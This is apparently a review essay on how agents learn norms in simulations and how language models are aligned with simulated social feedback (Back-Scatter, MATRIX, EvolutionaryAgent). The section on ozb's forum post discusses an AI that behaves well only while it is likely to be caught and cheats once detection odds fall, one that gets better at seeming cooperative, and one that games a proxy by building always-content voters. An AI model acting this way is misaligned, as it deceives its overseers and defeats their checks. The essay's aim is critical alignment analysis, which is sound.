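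An agent whose experience amounts to having met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates the share of punishers at 60%. Meeting one more non-punisher lowers the estimate to 59%. The researchers simulated a crisis of confidence by shrinking the counts to 1.2 and 0.8. This keeps the estimate at 60%, but a single non-punisher now lowers it to 40%, which gives the agent a reason to leave a group that is worth staying in. If nine in ten encounters involve silly rules, the agent can make many more observations before it risks much.

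With that mix and a low cost of enforcement, about 75% of the groups survived for 250 time steps after the crisis, with an average of 50 members. Among groups with fewer silly rules, even the survivors lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers dropped to 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up faster.

Silly rules are harmful when they take too many points from agents. When 60% of agents are punishers, an agent gains an average of 0.1 points from each important encounter, because it is the victim half the time and expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when it is. A punisher gives up points in every encounter to signal its type. Giving up 0.02 points per encounter adds up to 0.2 over ten encounters, which is more than the gain from one important encounter. Groups with that signaling loss and mostly silly rules soon collapsed.

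The model assumes that an agent who enforces a dress code will also enforce the rules that matter. In Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, the agents have to learn to punish from scratch, so any such connection must also be learned. Groups of eight agents collect berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent collects it, every further berry starts to yield only 1 point. The delay makes it very hard to tell which berry caused the drop.

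The game had three versions. The first had no taboo. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry looked a different colour to the other agents, and any agent that hit it with a beam gained 15 points while the eater lost 35. An agent that hit an unmarked agent lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. The third version also marked agents that ate one kind of harmless berry.

Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. One taboo helped them learn to avoid it, and a second helped more. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one. The researchers think the second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing, since chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, and agents learn to obey a taboo only once others punish reliably. Some populations with one taboo also went back to firing at unmarked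 agents, which didn't happen with two.

The groups with two taboos had higher total scores only in the middle of training. Even a correct punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a pointless rule can speed up learning, but not that it raises a group's score in the long run. It also doesn't show where taboos come from, because the environment supplied them and rewarded the enforcers.

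### Inferring rules from what nobody does

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that infers norms without relying on punishment. It assumes that everyone else follows the same unknown rules while pursuing their own interests. When an agent passes up an apple it could easily have eaten, the learner becomes more confident in any rule that would explain this.

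For example, suppose the learner gives a 10% probability to the rule "don't take apples from someone else's territory". It expects agents to walk past such apples 90% of the time if the rule exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Each time it sees an agent walk past, the odds in favour of the rule grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After nine such sightings, the probability is 96%. A single theft then multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which lowers the probability to 82%. The actual program calculates how likely each action is by working out what an agent would plan to do under each rule.

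In the experiments, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible rules. When five rules were in force, it became at least 95% confident in 83% of them on average. Methods that learn norms from punishment by trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. In one case it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also tended to miss a real rule that farmers must pay cleaners in apples, because farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed. Seeing a farmer punished for not paying would have corrected this mistake, but punishment wouldn't have helped with the first one, because the river never got dirty enough for anyone to be punished.

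Some norms survived as novices replaced agents that died. A prohibition on taking too many apples persisted even when agents lived only 50 steps. Obligations such as cleaning the river died out even when agents lived 600 steps, partly because fewer agents had to carry them out, so novices had fewer examples to observe. Three learners that started without norms also converged on a shared set, and many of those norms were silly.

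### Language models as newcomers

Language models have already read about many norms, so researchers have to invent rules that nobody has written down to test whether the models can learn a new one. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café, where one of 50 arbitrary rules applies. The rule might forbid a particular exit or require a zigzag queue. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X for one step. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks using what it then believes the rule is.

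Claude Opus 5 completed its tasks without any violations in 55.3% of episodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was in finding the rule. The human score of 88% counts only the best performance on each of 25 rules, so it shows that people can learn the rules but doesn't measure how well a typical person would do.

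The models learned mostly from their own violations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief and received no penalty, but the model gave it up only after being penalized itself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner relies on the kind of evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored. Fine-tuning a small model raised its score on unfamiliar rules from 0 to 13.7% at best, but it still made almost no use of what other agents did.

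*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a community of language models that debate exam questions. The community answers the newcomer with "No response." unless its message follows a hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". Newcomers that could only look back at the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a leading model. Adding a separate component that inferred the rule and edited the newcomer's messages helped, though the size of the improvement varied with the rule and the model.

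When the community had habits that it didn't enforce, the newcomers copied those too. In one case the rule required a certain symbol, and the newcomer concluded that every message also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomers kept copying these habits even when the researchers penalised it.

Li and colleagues found less of this. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and gave the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and its score stayed perfect on six of the eight. This may be because a red X appears at the moment of the violation, whereas silence, which is often closer to how people express disapproval, doesn't show which feature of a message was wrong.

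### When the group enforces a bad rule

In the berry game of Vinitsky and colleagues, some groups settled on planting blue berries, although no agent likes blue best. If a favourite berry is worth 2 points and any other berry 1, everyone in an all-blue field gets 1 point per berry. In an all-red field, half the agents would get 2 and the rest would still get 1. But an agent that plants red gets hit, even by agents that like red, because they get a bonus for hitting that agent.

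A newcomer that studies the sanctions will correctly learn that this group punishes red planters. If its designers treat the norm as a record of what the group wants, they will be wrong about every member. The diner who tips to avoid frowns presents the same problem, except that here all the agents sanction one another. The newcomer could learn what the agents prefer from choices the norm doesn't cover, such as which berry an agent eats when a red and a blue one are equally close, but not from records of who fired at whom.

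A norm can also suit most of the group and harm the rest. Some of the NormGym rules reserve doors or seats for agents with a certain shirt colour, so a perfect score requires the newcomer to respect segregated seating. This is fine for a test of learning, but a high score is no evidence of good judgement. The distinction between important and silly rules doesn't identify harmful norms either. A rule that keeps one group away from a well leaves more water for everyone else, so it counts as important by the definition above. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

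Norms also change, and *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on old children's stories may perpetuate parenting norms that people have since dropped. The frozen classifiers in the berry game carry a similar risk because they keep rewarding the punishments that were usual when they stopped learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether robots that enforce silly rules might entrench them, which is a greater worry when the rules are harmful.

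One could reply that a newcomer has little standing to overrule a community and should start by following its rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan similarly suggest that agents follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new rules with others when that is worth the effort. This seems sensible for queues and dress codes, but it is less reassuring when the familiar rule is harmful.

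### From living together to caring

None of these simulated agents were shown to care about one another. Köster and colleagues' agents obey because disobedience costs them 35 points, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's obey because the designers gave them an internal cost for breaking rules. Some people nevertheless hope that the right kind of shared life would make an AI care about others. One version of the argument is in *Half-baked alignment idea*, a forum post by a writer called ozb, who admits to not having thought it through. With the replies in the discussion that followed, it runs roughly as follows:

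1. In training, the AI lives among agents much weaker and much stronger than itself, and it can always expect to meet a stronger one.
2. It needs the others. Getting food takes several agents, there is enough for everyone, and a group of weak agents can defeat a strong one.
3. Stronger agents treat it the way it has treated weaker ones.
4. Respecting weaker agents therefore earns more reward, so training strengthens whatever produces that respect.
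5. What produces it is real concern, because altruism is hard to fake.
6. The concern extends to humans, even when the AI is the strongest agent around.

A designer can arrange the first three by building a suitable world, and the fourth then follows if training works well. The fifth and sixth are much harder to defend.

The main objection to norms learned among interacting agents is that the agents may cooperate only as a means to an end. Suppose an agent gains 5 points by cheating a weaker agent but loses 40 if a stronger agent finds out. If the chance of being found out is 20%, the expected penalty is 8 points, so a purely calculating agent behaves well, just as an agent that cares about others would. If the chance falls to 10%, the expected penalty is 4 points and the calculating agent cheats. A very capable AI surrounded by humans might put the chance lower still.

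*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how much an agent's compliance with norms depends on external reward. Designers could do this by lowering the chance of punishment and watching what the agent does. They couldn't produce concern for others by training the agent where punishment is unlikely, because reinforcement learning would reward it for cheating. They could add a penalty for cheating by hand, but then they would again be specifying values themselves.

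ozb's reply is to train a separate "conscience" in the simulation and keep it fixed while the rest of the AI goes on learning. This would stop the AI from unlearning its concern, but if the conscience was calculating all along, it will still cheat when the odds change. Another defender wants to keep the odds high in the real world. AIs would have only the authority that humans and other AIs grant them, and others could inspect their logs and vote them out. That might be a good way to govern AI systems, but it would work by deterrence and wouldn't need the AI to care about anyone.

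Critics also expect an arms race, in which some agents get better at seeming cooperative while others get better at catching them. ozb answers that humans faced the same race and still evolved some real altruism, because it was easier than faking it. ozb adds that designers can favour cooperation more strongly than nature did. The critics respond that an average human isn't nearly trustworthy enough, since we wouldn't give a random person the nuclear codes.

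The AI might also learn to care about a proxy. If it values contented agents, or the votes of other agents, it could build a swarm of simple AIs that are always content and always vote for it. ozb concedes that the problem is real, but suggests that the AI might not do this because the strategy wouldn't work in the simulation. I don't find this convincing, because training would then never have discouraged the strategy. The other defender would give votes only to humans, but then the designers are again putting in the right answer by hand.

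Concern for other AIs might also fail to extend to humans, which ozb calls a key danger. To address this, ozb suggests giving the simulated agents random superficial traits, so that the learner judges others by their choices. ozb later adds a special class of agents that can't be copied, to represent humans, and a penalty for harming them. Reciprocity is also risky, because an AI that returns bad treatment might mistake a friendly pat on the back for an attack.

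A more general hope is to find a good reward function by simulating many societies with different reward functions and keeping the ones whose agents turn out well. But a reward function with a hundred adjustable numbers and ten settings for each has 10^100 possible combinations, far too many to try. Critics add that if every combination produces a dangerous agent, even a perfect search will fail.

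Defenders reply that it is easier to write down the requirements a good result must meet than to write the reward function, and that those requirements can guide a search. The critics agree that some trial and error is unavoidable. For example, people's innate drives vary in strength, and both extremes tend to cause serious trouble, but nobody can calculate the right strength in advance. The critics want to use theory first to find a family of reward functions that contains some good ones, and then use simulation to tune them. Even then, an AI that passes every test by being compassionate towards other AIs could still be indifferent to humans.

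## Training a language model on simulated social feedback

Researchers can record what happens in a simulated society and train a separate language model on the record, instead of placing a learner in the society. The trained model then talks to real people. Liu and colleagues did this with the society of a hundred agents in the opening example.

### How neighbours improve an answer

They built three such societies and had a different OpenAI model play the agents in each: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The agents discussed 9,662 questions from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected for RLHF. The researchers call the cycle of answering and revising Back-Scatter:

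1. The program searches the agent's memory for the most similar question it has already answered. If the two questions are similar enough, the old answer goes into the prompt, which keeps the agent's opinions consistent.
2. The agent drafts an answer, and the program picks some of the agents within range to give feedback on it.
3. The agent revises its draft, and the program stores the new version in its memory.
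4. An observer, played by ChatGPT without any memory, rates the answer before and after the revision. It gives one mark from 1 to 7 for agreement with social values and another for engagement, meaning how much it would like to continue the conversation.

The simulation ends when the product of the two average marks stops rising. Using the product discourages agents from refusing everything. A curt refusal marked 7 for values and 2 for engagement scores 14, while an answer marked 5 for both scores 25.

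### Three stages of training

Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had already trained to follow instructions. They kept LLaMA out of the simulations because training a model on its own output can make it worse. They report 169,000 training samples, but their appendix lists 42,000 and 93,800 for the two versions of the data they released.

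Training has three stages:

- Imitation. The model sees several answers to the same question and learns to produce the one with the highest rating and avoid the others.
- Self-critic. The model sees a question and an answer, and learns to write the feedback that the neighbours gave. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
- Realignment. The prompt contains a question together with a bad answer to it, and the model learns to write a criticism followed by a better answer.

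Imitation and realignment use a contrastive loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = L(best) + 0.2 × sum over the other answers of max(0, L(best) − L(other) + M × difference in rating)

Each batch contains the best answer and three others. L is the usual fine-tuning loss, which is lower for answers the model is more likely to give. M is a constant that sets how much less likely an answer should become for each point its rating falls below the best answer's. Suppose M is 0.1 and the best answer has a rating of 6 and a loss of 2.0.

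| Other answer | Rating | Loss | Gap in loss required | Actual gap | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The penalties add up to 0.8, so the loss is 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 2.16. B gets the largest penalty even though C has the worst rating, because the model is currently more likely to give B than the best answer. A is already unlikely enough and adds nothing. (The pseudocode in the paper differs slightly from the formula. It averages the three differences before it discards negative values, so A's surplus would offset some of the penalty for B and C, and the loss would be 2.04.)

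Like DPO, this method needs no separate reward model. Standard DPO uses only which of two answers was better, whereas this method also uses the difference between their ratings. It requires four times as large a gap between answers rated 6 and 2 as between answers rated 6 and 5.

### What the training achieved

People rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 10 on 200 questions from the same dataset as the training questions, with no overlap. An adversarial version of the test adds a bad answer to the end of each question to try to make the model produce a similar answer. In Moral Stories, a separate test, the model chooses between a moral and an immoral action in an everyday situation. All the methods below the first row were trained on the recorded simulations, except ChatGPT, which is included for reference.

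| Model or method | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | Moral Stories (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca before training | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.63 |
| Imitation and self-critic only | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.72 |
| All three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.84 |

The most impressive result is the score of 8.23 on adversarial questions, but much of the lead over DPO may come from practice with the test's format. The realignment stage trains the model on prompts that contain a question and a bad answer, as the adversarial test does, and without that stage the score is 6.59. Practice with the format can't explain all of the improvement from realignment, though, because the stage also raised the score on ordinary questions, which contain no bad answers, from 6.56 to 7.35.

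In a separate study with 206 American participants, the trained model scored about as well as ChatGPT on harmlessness (5.52 against 5.69 out of 7) and better on engagement (4.68 against 4.15). Its answers rarely began with a statement that it was an AI language model, while ChatGPT's often did at the time.

Liu and colleagues list several limits besides the fixed norms and mainstream values already mentioned. They worked almost entirely in English, and text leaves out body language and other cues that people use to show approval. Some of the trained model's answers were generic. Each simulated conversation had only one question and one answer, so the model never learned to ask what a user wants before refusing a request that merely sounds dangerous.

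### One model in every role

Liu and colleagues relied on models much stronger than the one they trained. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, tried to do without stronger models. In their simulator, MATRIX, a single model plays everyone a request might affect. They mostly used versions of Wizard-Vicuna, an openly available model without safety training, with up to 30 billion parameters.

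In one example, a user asks how to steal money from a bank, and the model lists robbery, card skimming and online fraud. The simulation then runs as follows:

1. The model invents the people involved: a robber with money problems, a bank employee and a police officer. It can also invent objects, such as the bank itself, each with a written description of its state. The experiments allowed at most four roles.
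2. The program breaks the model's answer into steps, and the robber begins to carry them out.
3. A modulator, played by the same model, checks whether each action makes sense given what has happened so far, and rejects those that don't. It updates the objects that the action affects and notes any harm the action might do.
4. The modulator decides who would notice the action and informs only those people, so the robber can keep secrets. The people it informs react in character.
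5. The scene ends when nobody has anything left to do, when the robber's actions stop making sense, or after twelve actions. The modulator summarises the consequences, which in this case include frightened staff and customers who lose trust in banks.
6. The model reads the summary, criticises its original answer and writes a new one.

In a test with a small model, answering this way took 342 seconds on average, compared with 3.5 seconds without the simulation. Pang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on the revised answers and the simulated dialogues, after which it could answer directly in about 6 seconds.

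After training only on revised answers to harmful requests, the model did worse on a test of general ability and could no longer run useful simulations. Its win rate with MATRIX was 21.4%, compared with 92.0% before any training. Perhaps a model that has learned to refuse is also worse at playing harmful characters, such as a robber. Adding helpful answers and the simulated dialogues to the training data prevented both problems.

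### Who judged the answers

GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of competing models on 100 questions from each of four test sets. It judged each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. The table gives the range across the four sets for the 30-billion-parameter model.

| Rival | MATRIX wins | MATRIX loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model without training | 80–84% | 2–11% |
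| Critique and revision by fixed principles | 76–90% | 5–11% |
| Liu and colleagues' method (simplified) | 73–80% | 4–13% |
| RLCD | 44–66% | 18–41% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58–74% | 21–33% |

The second competing method comes from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. RLCD trains a model to prefer the answers it gives when prompted to be harmless over those it gives when prompted to be harmful.

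The third row is not a fair test of Liu and colleagues' method. Pang and colleagues couldn't get the training code, so they had their own untrained model rate the answers and then fine-tuned on the highest-rated ones. This version leaves out the stronger neighbours, the contrastive loss and the realignment stage.

The researchers also told GPT-4 to reward helpfulness and detail. When they asked it to judge harmlessness alone on one of the test sets, the win rate over RLCD fell from 66% to 46%, and ties rose from 13% to 38%.

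Thirty-five volunteers compared the MATRIX model's answers with GPT-4's. Each rated 25 pairs, giving 875 ratings for each size of MATRIX model, and they preferred the MATRIX model even when it had only 13 billion parameters. However, all the questions were harmful requests, which GPT-4 could also refuse. When asked how to burn a car to destroy evidence, GPT-4 replied with a one-sentence apology. The larger MATRIX model wrote four paragraphs about criminal penalties, air pollution and the danger of the fire spreading. It also advised the user on "protecting evidence", which seems to miss the point of the question. The volunteers may well have preferred refusals that gave reasons, which is useful to know when designing an assistant but doesn't show that the MATRIX model had better values than GPT-4.

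All the models in both studies date from 2022 to 2024, and OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024. The scores are still useful for comparing the methods, but of little use for judging current systems.

### A theorem with a demanding condition

Pang and colleagues also try to prove that MATRIX does at least as well as critique by fixed principles. They count an answer as acceptable if it is harmless and helpful. They define the effectiveness of fixed-principle critique, ξ, as the highest probability, over all possible questions, that revising an answer by those principles makes it acceptable.

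The proof assumes that MATRIX has some chance of producing an acceptable answer to every question, that revising with all the criticisms from a simulation works at least as well as revising with any one of them, and that the criticisms are of steady quality, as measured by a number λ. In a long simulation, a typical single criticism leads to an acceptable answer with a probability of roughly e^(−λ) or more, which is 90% if λ is 0.1 and 37% if λ is 1.

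Under these assumptions, MATRIX is at least as good as its rival on every question if

√ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^(−λ))

If λ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.69, so ξ must be below about 0.48. If λ is 1, the right-hand side is 0.20 and ξ must be below about 0.04, so the theorem covers only rivals that almost never succeed.

Pang and colleagues argue that the condition is fairly easy to satisfy because general principles are too abstract to help a model much with a particular question. They didn't measure ξ or λ, though, and ξ is a maximum over all questions, including easy ones. For example, a model asked how many kilometres there are in a mile will almost always give an acceptable answer after revising it by general principles. If the model succeeds 95% of the time on even one such question, the condition requires λ to be below 0.0006, so practically every criticism in the simulation has to work.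 One could restrict the theorem to harmful questions, where ξ might be low, but would then have to measure ξ.

The conclusion also follows largely from the assumptions. If single criticisms succeed 90% of the time, and all of them together do at least as well as the best one, then MATRIX succeeds about 90% of the time and beats any rival that never does better than 48%. It remains unclear whether simulated criticisms are that good. Better evidence comes from the direct comparison, in which MATRIX, without fine-tuning, beat critique by fixed principles in 80 to 94% of cases, as judged by GPT-4.

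### Does the society add any values?

Both studies rely on an analogy with how people acquire values. People learn values through social interaction, and simulated interaction resembles the real kind, so a model can learn values from simulated interaction.

Simulated social feedback only weakly resembles the feedback children get from other people. A child who takes a friend's toy may be surprised when the friend cries, and learns something new from that reaction. When the bank employee in MATRIX is frightened, the fright is the model's own prediction of how a bank employee would react. In the society of Liu and colleagues, the feedback comes from outside the learner, but from other language models with a list of values in their prompts. Apart from the questions, no new information about people enters either simulation. The trained model's values must therefore come from the models that simulated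 the society, from the prompts or from the learner's own earlier training.

This suggests that the training may simply have been distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the answers of another, usually stronger, model. If the society only distils its members' values, training on the answers of a single agent should work about as well.

Liu and colleagues compared training data from a single agent with data from the full society, and the society's advantage depended on the test. On ordinary questions, data from a single agent raised Alpaca's score from 5.49 to 7.22, and data from the full society raised it to 7.35, so the single agent provided 93% of the gain. On a test of resistance to toxic prompts, where higher is better, the score rose from 10.6 to 11.5 with a single agent and to 13.7 with the society, so the single agent provided less than a third of the gain. A newer version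 of LLaMA gave similar results. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of feedback for a lone agent, whose answers never improve on its first attempt.

They also compared the society with ordinary distillation from agents without memory, and found that the society's data led to faster learning and better results. This comparison seems to change both memory and interaction between agents at once, so it's hard to tell how much the interaction contributed.

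Other results look more like distillation. When Liu and colleagues trained two of Google's PaLM 2 models on the same data, the smaller one improved from 6.21 to 7.49 on ordinary questions and the larger one only from 7.33 to 7.55. The larger model was reputedly about the size of GPT-3.5, so it probably had less to learn from a simulated society whose members were models of that generation. ChatGPT scored 7.72 on the same scale, which goes up to 10. If interaction had produced better values than the members already had, we might expect the best of the trained models to clearly outscore ChatGPT, but they didn't.

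Liu and colleagues also repeated the experiment using only models trained without a reward model, such as text-davinci-002, to play the agents. The score barely fell, from 7.35 to 7.31, so the learner didn't need neighbours trained with RLHF. But if ChatGPT still served as the observer, human preferences could have entered through its ratings, which determined which answers counted as good.

MATRIX uses only one model, so it can't be distillation from a stronger one. Pang and colleagues write that it works by activating knowledge of social norms that the model already has, not by "creating new knowledge". In an experiment that supports this, they had one model write the first answers and another run the simulation, and compared the results with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. When a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the first answers, replacing a simulator of the same size with one of 30 billion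 raised the win rate from 41% to 61%. Using a larger model for the first answers as well raised it only to 66%, so the quality of the result depended mainly on how well the simulating model could predict people.

More simulated people and more actions also led to safer answers. The win rate rose from just above 50% with criticism of a single action to above 70% with criticism of more than four. Simulating the consequences seems to have helped more than extra attempts or debate did, which suggests that the gain didn't come simply from the extra computation in longer simulations. On Anthropic's questions, MATRIX won 78% to 14% against a method that wrote 16 answers and used a reward model to pick the best, and 77% to 12% against one in which three copies of the model debated the answer over three rounds.

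A model can apparently predict that a robbery will terrify the staff and still explain how to commit one, because the user asked only about methods. A simulation makes that prediction influence the answer, which can make the model's behaviour more consistent with what it has already learned. People do something similar when they imagine how a remark will sound before they make it, and a defender of the analogy could reasonably call this part of moral learning.

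Simulated feedback can't correct the model's mistaken beliefs about people. If the model wrongly believes that bereaved families want brisk, practical advice, the simulated widow will thank it for being brisk, and training will reinforce a mistake that a real widow would have corrected. Errors like this are most likely for groups that appear rarely in the training text.

Neither study was designed to detect such errors, because nearly everyone agrees on the answers to most of the questions, such as whether an assistant should help with a bank robbery. A stronger test would use questions on which real people's reactions differ from the model's predictions. Another would give the society a norm that is absent from every model's training data, like the arbitrary rules in NormGym, and check whether a learner trained on the record learns it. Success would at least show that a norm can be learned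 from the record, though the researchers would still have put it there.

### Selecting agents under changing norms

Liu and colleagues suggest giving the agents access to current information on the web so that a society's norms don't go out of date. In *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) centre their design on changing norms. Their virtual society runs from 2000 to 2050, and each decade is one generation with its own norm. One norm is to put environmental sustainability first, and another is to distribute the benefits of technology fairly.

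Each agent has a personality, a career and a set of views about the world and about what matters in life. In each generation the method, EvolutionaryAgent, does the following:

1. The agents go about their lives, and the program records what they do.
2. An observer, which can be a person or a language model, reads the record and the agent's answers to a questionnaire about the current norm. It gives the agent a fitness score and written feedback.
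3. The agents with the highest scores survive and have offspring, which replace the agents with the lowest scores.
4. An offspring takes its personality, career and views from either parent with equal probability, so one in four starts as a copy of a single parent. A language model may then rewrite some of these traits to suit the norm.
5. The program writes the next decade's norm from the behaviour of the most successful agents and from a long-term direction that the researchers have chosen, such as a world where sustainable technology has ended poverty.

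Li and colleagues report that the agents matched the successive norms better and better and remained competent at general tasks. Selection acted only on the agents' descriptions and memories, so the underlying language model never changed. Updating the agents when a norm changes therefore takes little compute, since nobody has to retrain the model.

This is only a partly convincing answer to the criticism that simulated norms are static. The norms do change, but *Agentic Large Language Models* rightly calls the method a "controlled approach", because the researchers choose both the starting point and the direction. Real norms often change in directions that nobody chose. The test is also somewhat circular, since each new norm comes from the behaviour of the agents that did best under the old one, and their descendants then have to satisfy it. An assistant in the real world would first have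 to notice that a norm had changed, whereas the observer in the simulation already knows.

The observer also matters because selection favours whatever earns a high score, and in this society the score is agreement with the norm. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) presents a mathematical model of selection among AI agents. In a population of purely selfish agents, a newcomer of any other type earns less than they do, so selection removes it. The paper suggests that developers should train agents to detect how others behave and to make their own good behaviour visible, because cooperative agents can only reward one another if they can tell who is cooperative.

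### Assistants that hold their users back

Outdated norms could also do more harm than making an assistant seem old-fashioned. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that influences them. Circumstances favour certain values, and these favoured values drift by an amount v at each step. The user's values move a fraction w of the way towards the favoured values and a fraction a of the way towards the assistant's estimate of the user's values. The estimate moves a fraction k of the way towards the user's current values.

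If we leave out random variation and the influence of neighbours, these rules imply that the user's values settle at a constant distance behind the favoured ones:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + a / k)

Without an assistant, a is zero and the lag is v / w. If a is 0.2 and the assistant updates its estimate just as fast (k = 0.2), the lag doubles. If k is only 0.02, the lag is eleven times as long as it would be without an assistant. If the assistant never updates, the lag keeps growing. The assistant has no values of its own and only reflects what its user used to think, but it still increases the user's lag. Tomašev and colleagues call the extreme case value lock-in. They add that users won't necessarily notice, because users in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, even if neither has kept up with the world.

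In the model, one set of values suits the circumstances best and people tend to move towards it. This assumption is plausible for norms such as how quickly to answer a message, but less so for moral questions. Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that resisting a social change is sometimes a moral necessity. An assistant that updates quickly would adopt its user's new views as readily when the user joins a moral panic as when the user gives up a prejudice.

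### How later training can undo the lesson

A model that has learned good conduct from social feedback may later go through training that rewards only finishing tasks. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study this with a learner that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The learner counts how often the environment has rewarded each choice and chooses roughly in proportion to those counts. They call this process socialization when humans supply the rewards.

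Matching the frequencies can help a line of copied agents grow, even though it lowers a single agent's success rate. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and conduct the other 20%, an agent that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, and one that chooses it 80% of the time succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But when many copies of an agent face the same situation and only those that make the rewarded choice reproduce, a line that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. A line that splits its copies 80 to 20 between task and conduct grows fastest in the long run. Where humans never reward breaking the rule, the best share of copies that break it is zero.

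Suppose such a learner starts with one imaginary case of each kind and then sees 100 conflicts. Humans reward conduct in 90 of them, so the learner now puts the task first 11% of the time (11 cases out of 102). Its developers then move it to a sandbox that rewards only the task. It puts the task first 36% of the time after 40 sandbox cases, and half the time after 80. If it had seen 1,000 conflicts with humans in the same proportions, it would take 800 sandbox cases to reach one half. More experience with humans therefore slows the change, but violations become more frequent well before the learner reaches one half. If it keeps only its last 100 cases, 100 sandbox cases erase all the human feedback, however much there was.

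Brennan and colleagues tested these ideas only on small neural networks, and they don't claim that language models work the same way. If they do, developers who train a language model on simulated feedback would have to keep some of that feedback in all later training. For conduct where a single violation would be disastrous, Brennan and colleagues consider a fixed prohibition. Later experience couldn't weaken it, or correct it if it turned out to be wrong.

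Their learner also cannot tell good rewards from bad ones, so a badly designed or manipulated environment socialises it just as effectively as a good one. This applies especially to the methods of Liu and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues, in which language models supply the rewards that are supposed to come from humans.

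## Representing a person's values in a simulated agent

When language models react in place of people, what the learner learns depends on how closely the models resemble those people. An agent can resemble a person closely in one respect and not at all in another.

### Four kinds of fidelity

Suppose 100 townspeople rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how willing the town should be to take in refugees. Fifty answer 2 and fifty answer 6. If 100 agents replace them and all answer 4, the agents match the town's average, even though no townsperson answered 4 and the town's disagreement is lost.

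If half the agents answer 2 and half answer 6, they also match the spread of people's answers, and a pollster could use them. But if the designer assigned those answers at random, only about half the agents agree with the person they represent, so asking Maria's agent what Maria wants is no more accurate than tossing a coin.

The designer could instead give each agent its own person's answer. Maria's answer is 6, so when the town looks for host families, her agent offers her spare room. Maria herself doesn't, so the agent matches her answer but not her behavior.

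Agents that matched every individual perfectly would also match the average and spread of the group's answers, but agents that match individuals imperfectly may get either one wrong. If 90 of 100 people answer yes to a question, agents that all answer yes are right about 90% of the people, but their answers have no spread.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) simulates whole populations. It measures error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the simulated and real distributions to agree. On opinion surveys this was about 6%, with a model that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews or individual records. The results can't show whether the model would be right about a particular person, because no simulated respondent corresponds to a real one. Using the national figure alone also achieves much of the accuracy. On questions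 held out from training, it was off by 5.6%, compared with 4.5% for the model.

### Profiles made from values

The simplest way to simulate a person is to give the model a demographic persona, such as "a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio". Many people fit that description, so the model fills in her other traits from what it associates with the group. A value profile adds information about what matters to her as an individual.

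In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a list of ten basic values that has been widely used. He arranged them in a circle so that neighbouring values tend to be compatible and opposite ones tend to conflict.

| Part of the circle | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Openness to change | self-direction (choosing for oneself), stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (success by society's standards), power (status and control over others) |
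| Conservation | security, conformity (not upsetting others), tradition |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to), universalism (the welfare of everyone and of nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, and conservation is opposite openness to change, so an agent that ranks both tradition and stimulation at the top would represent an unusual person.

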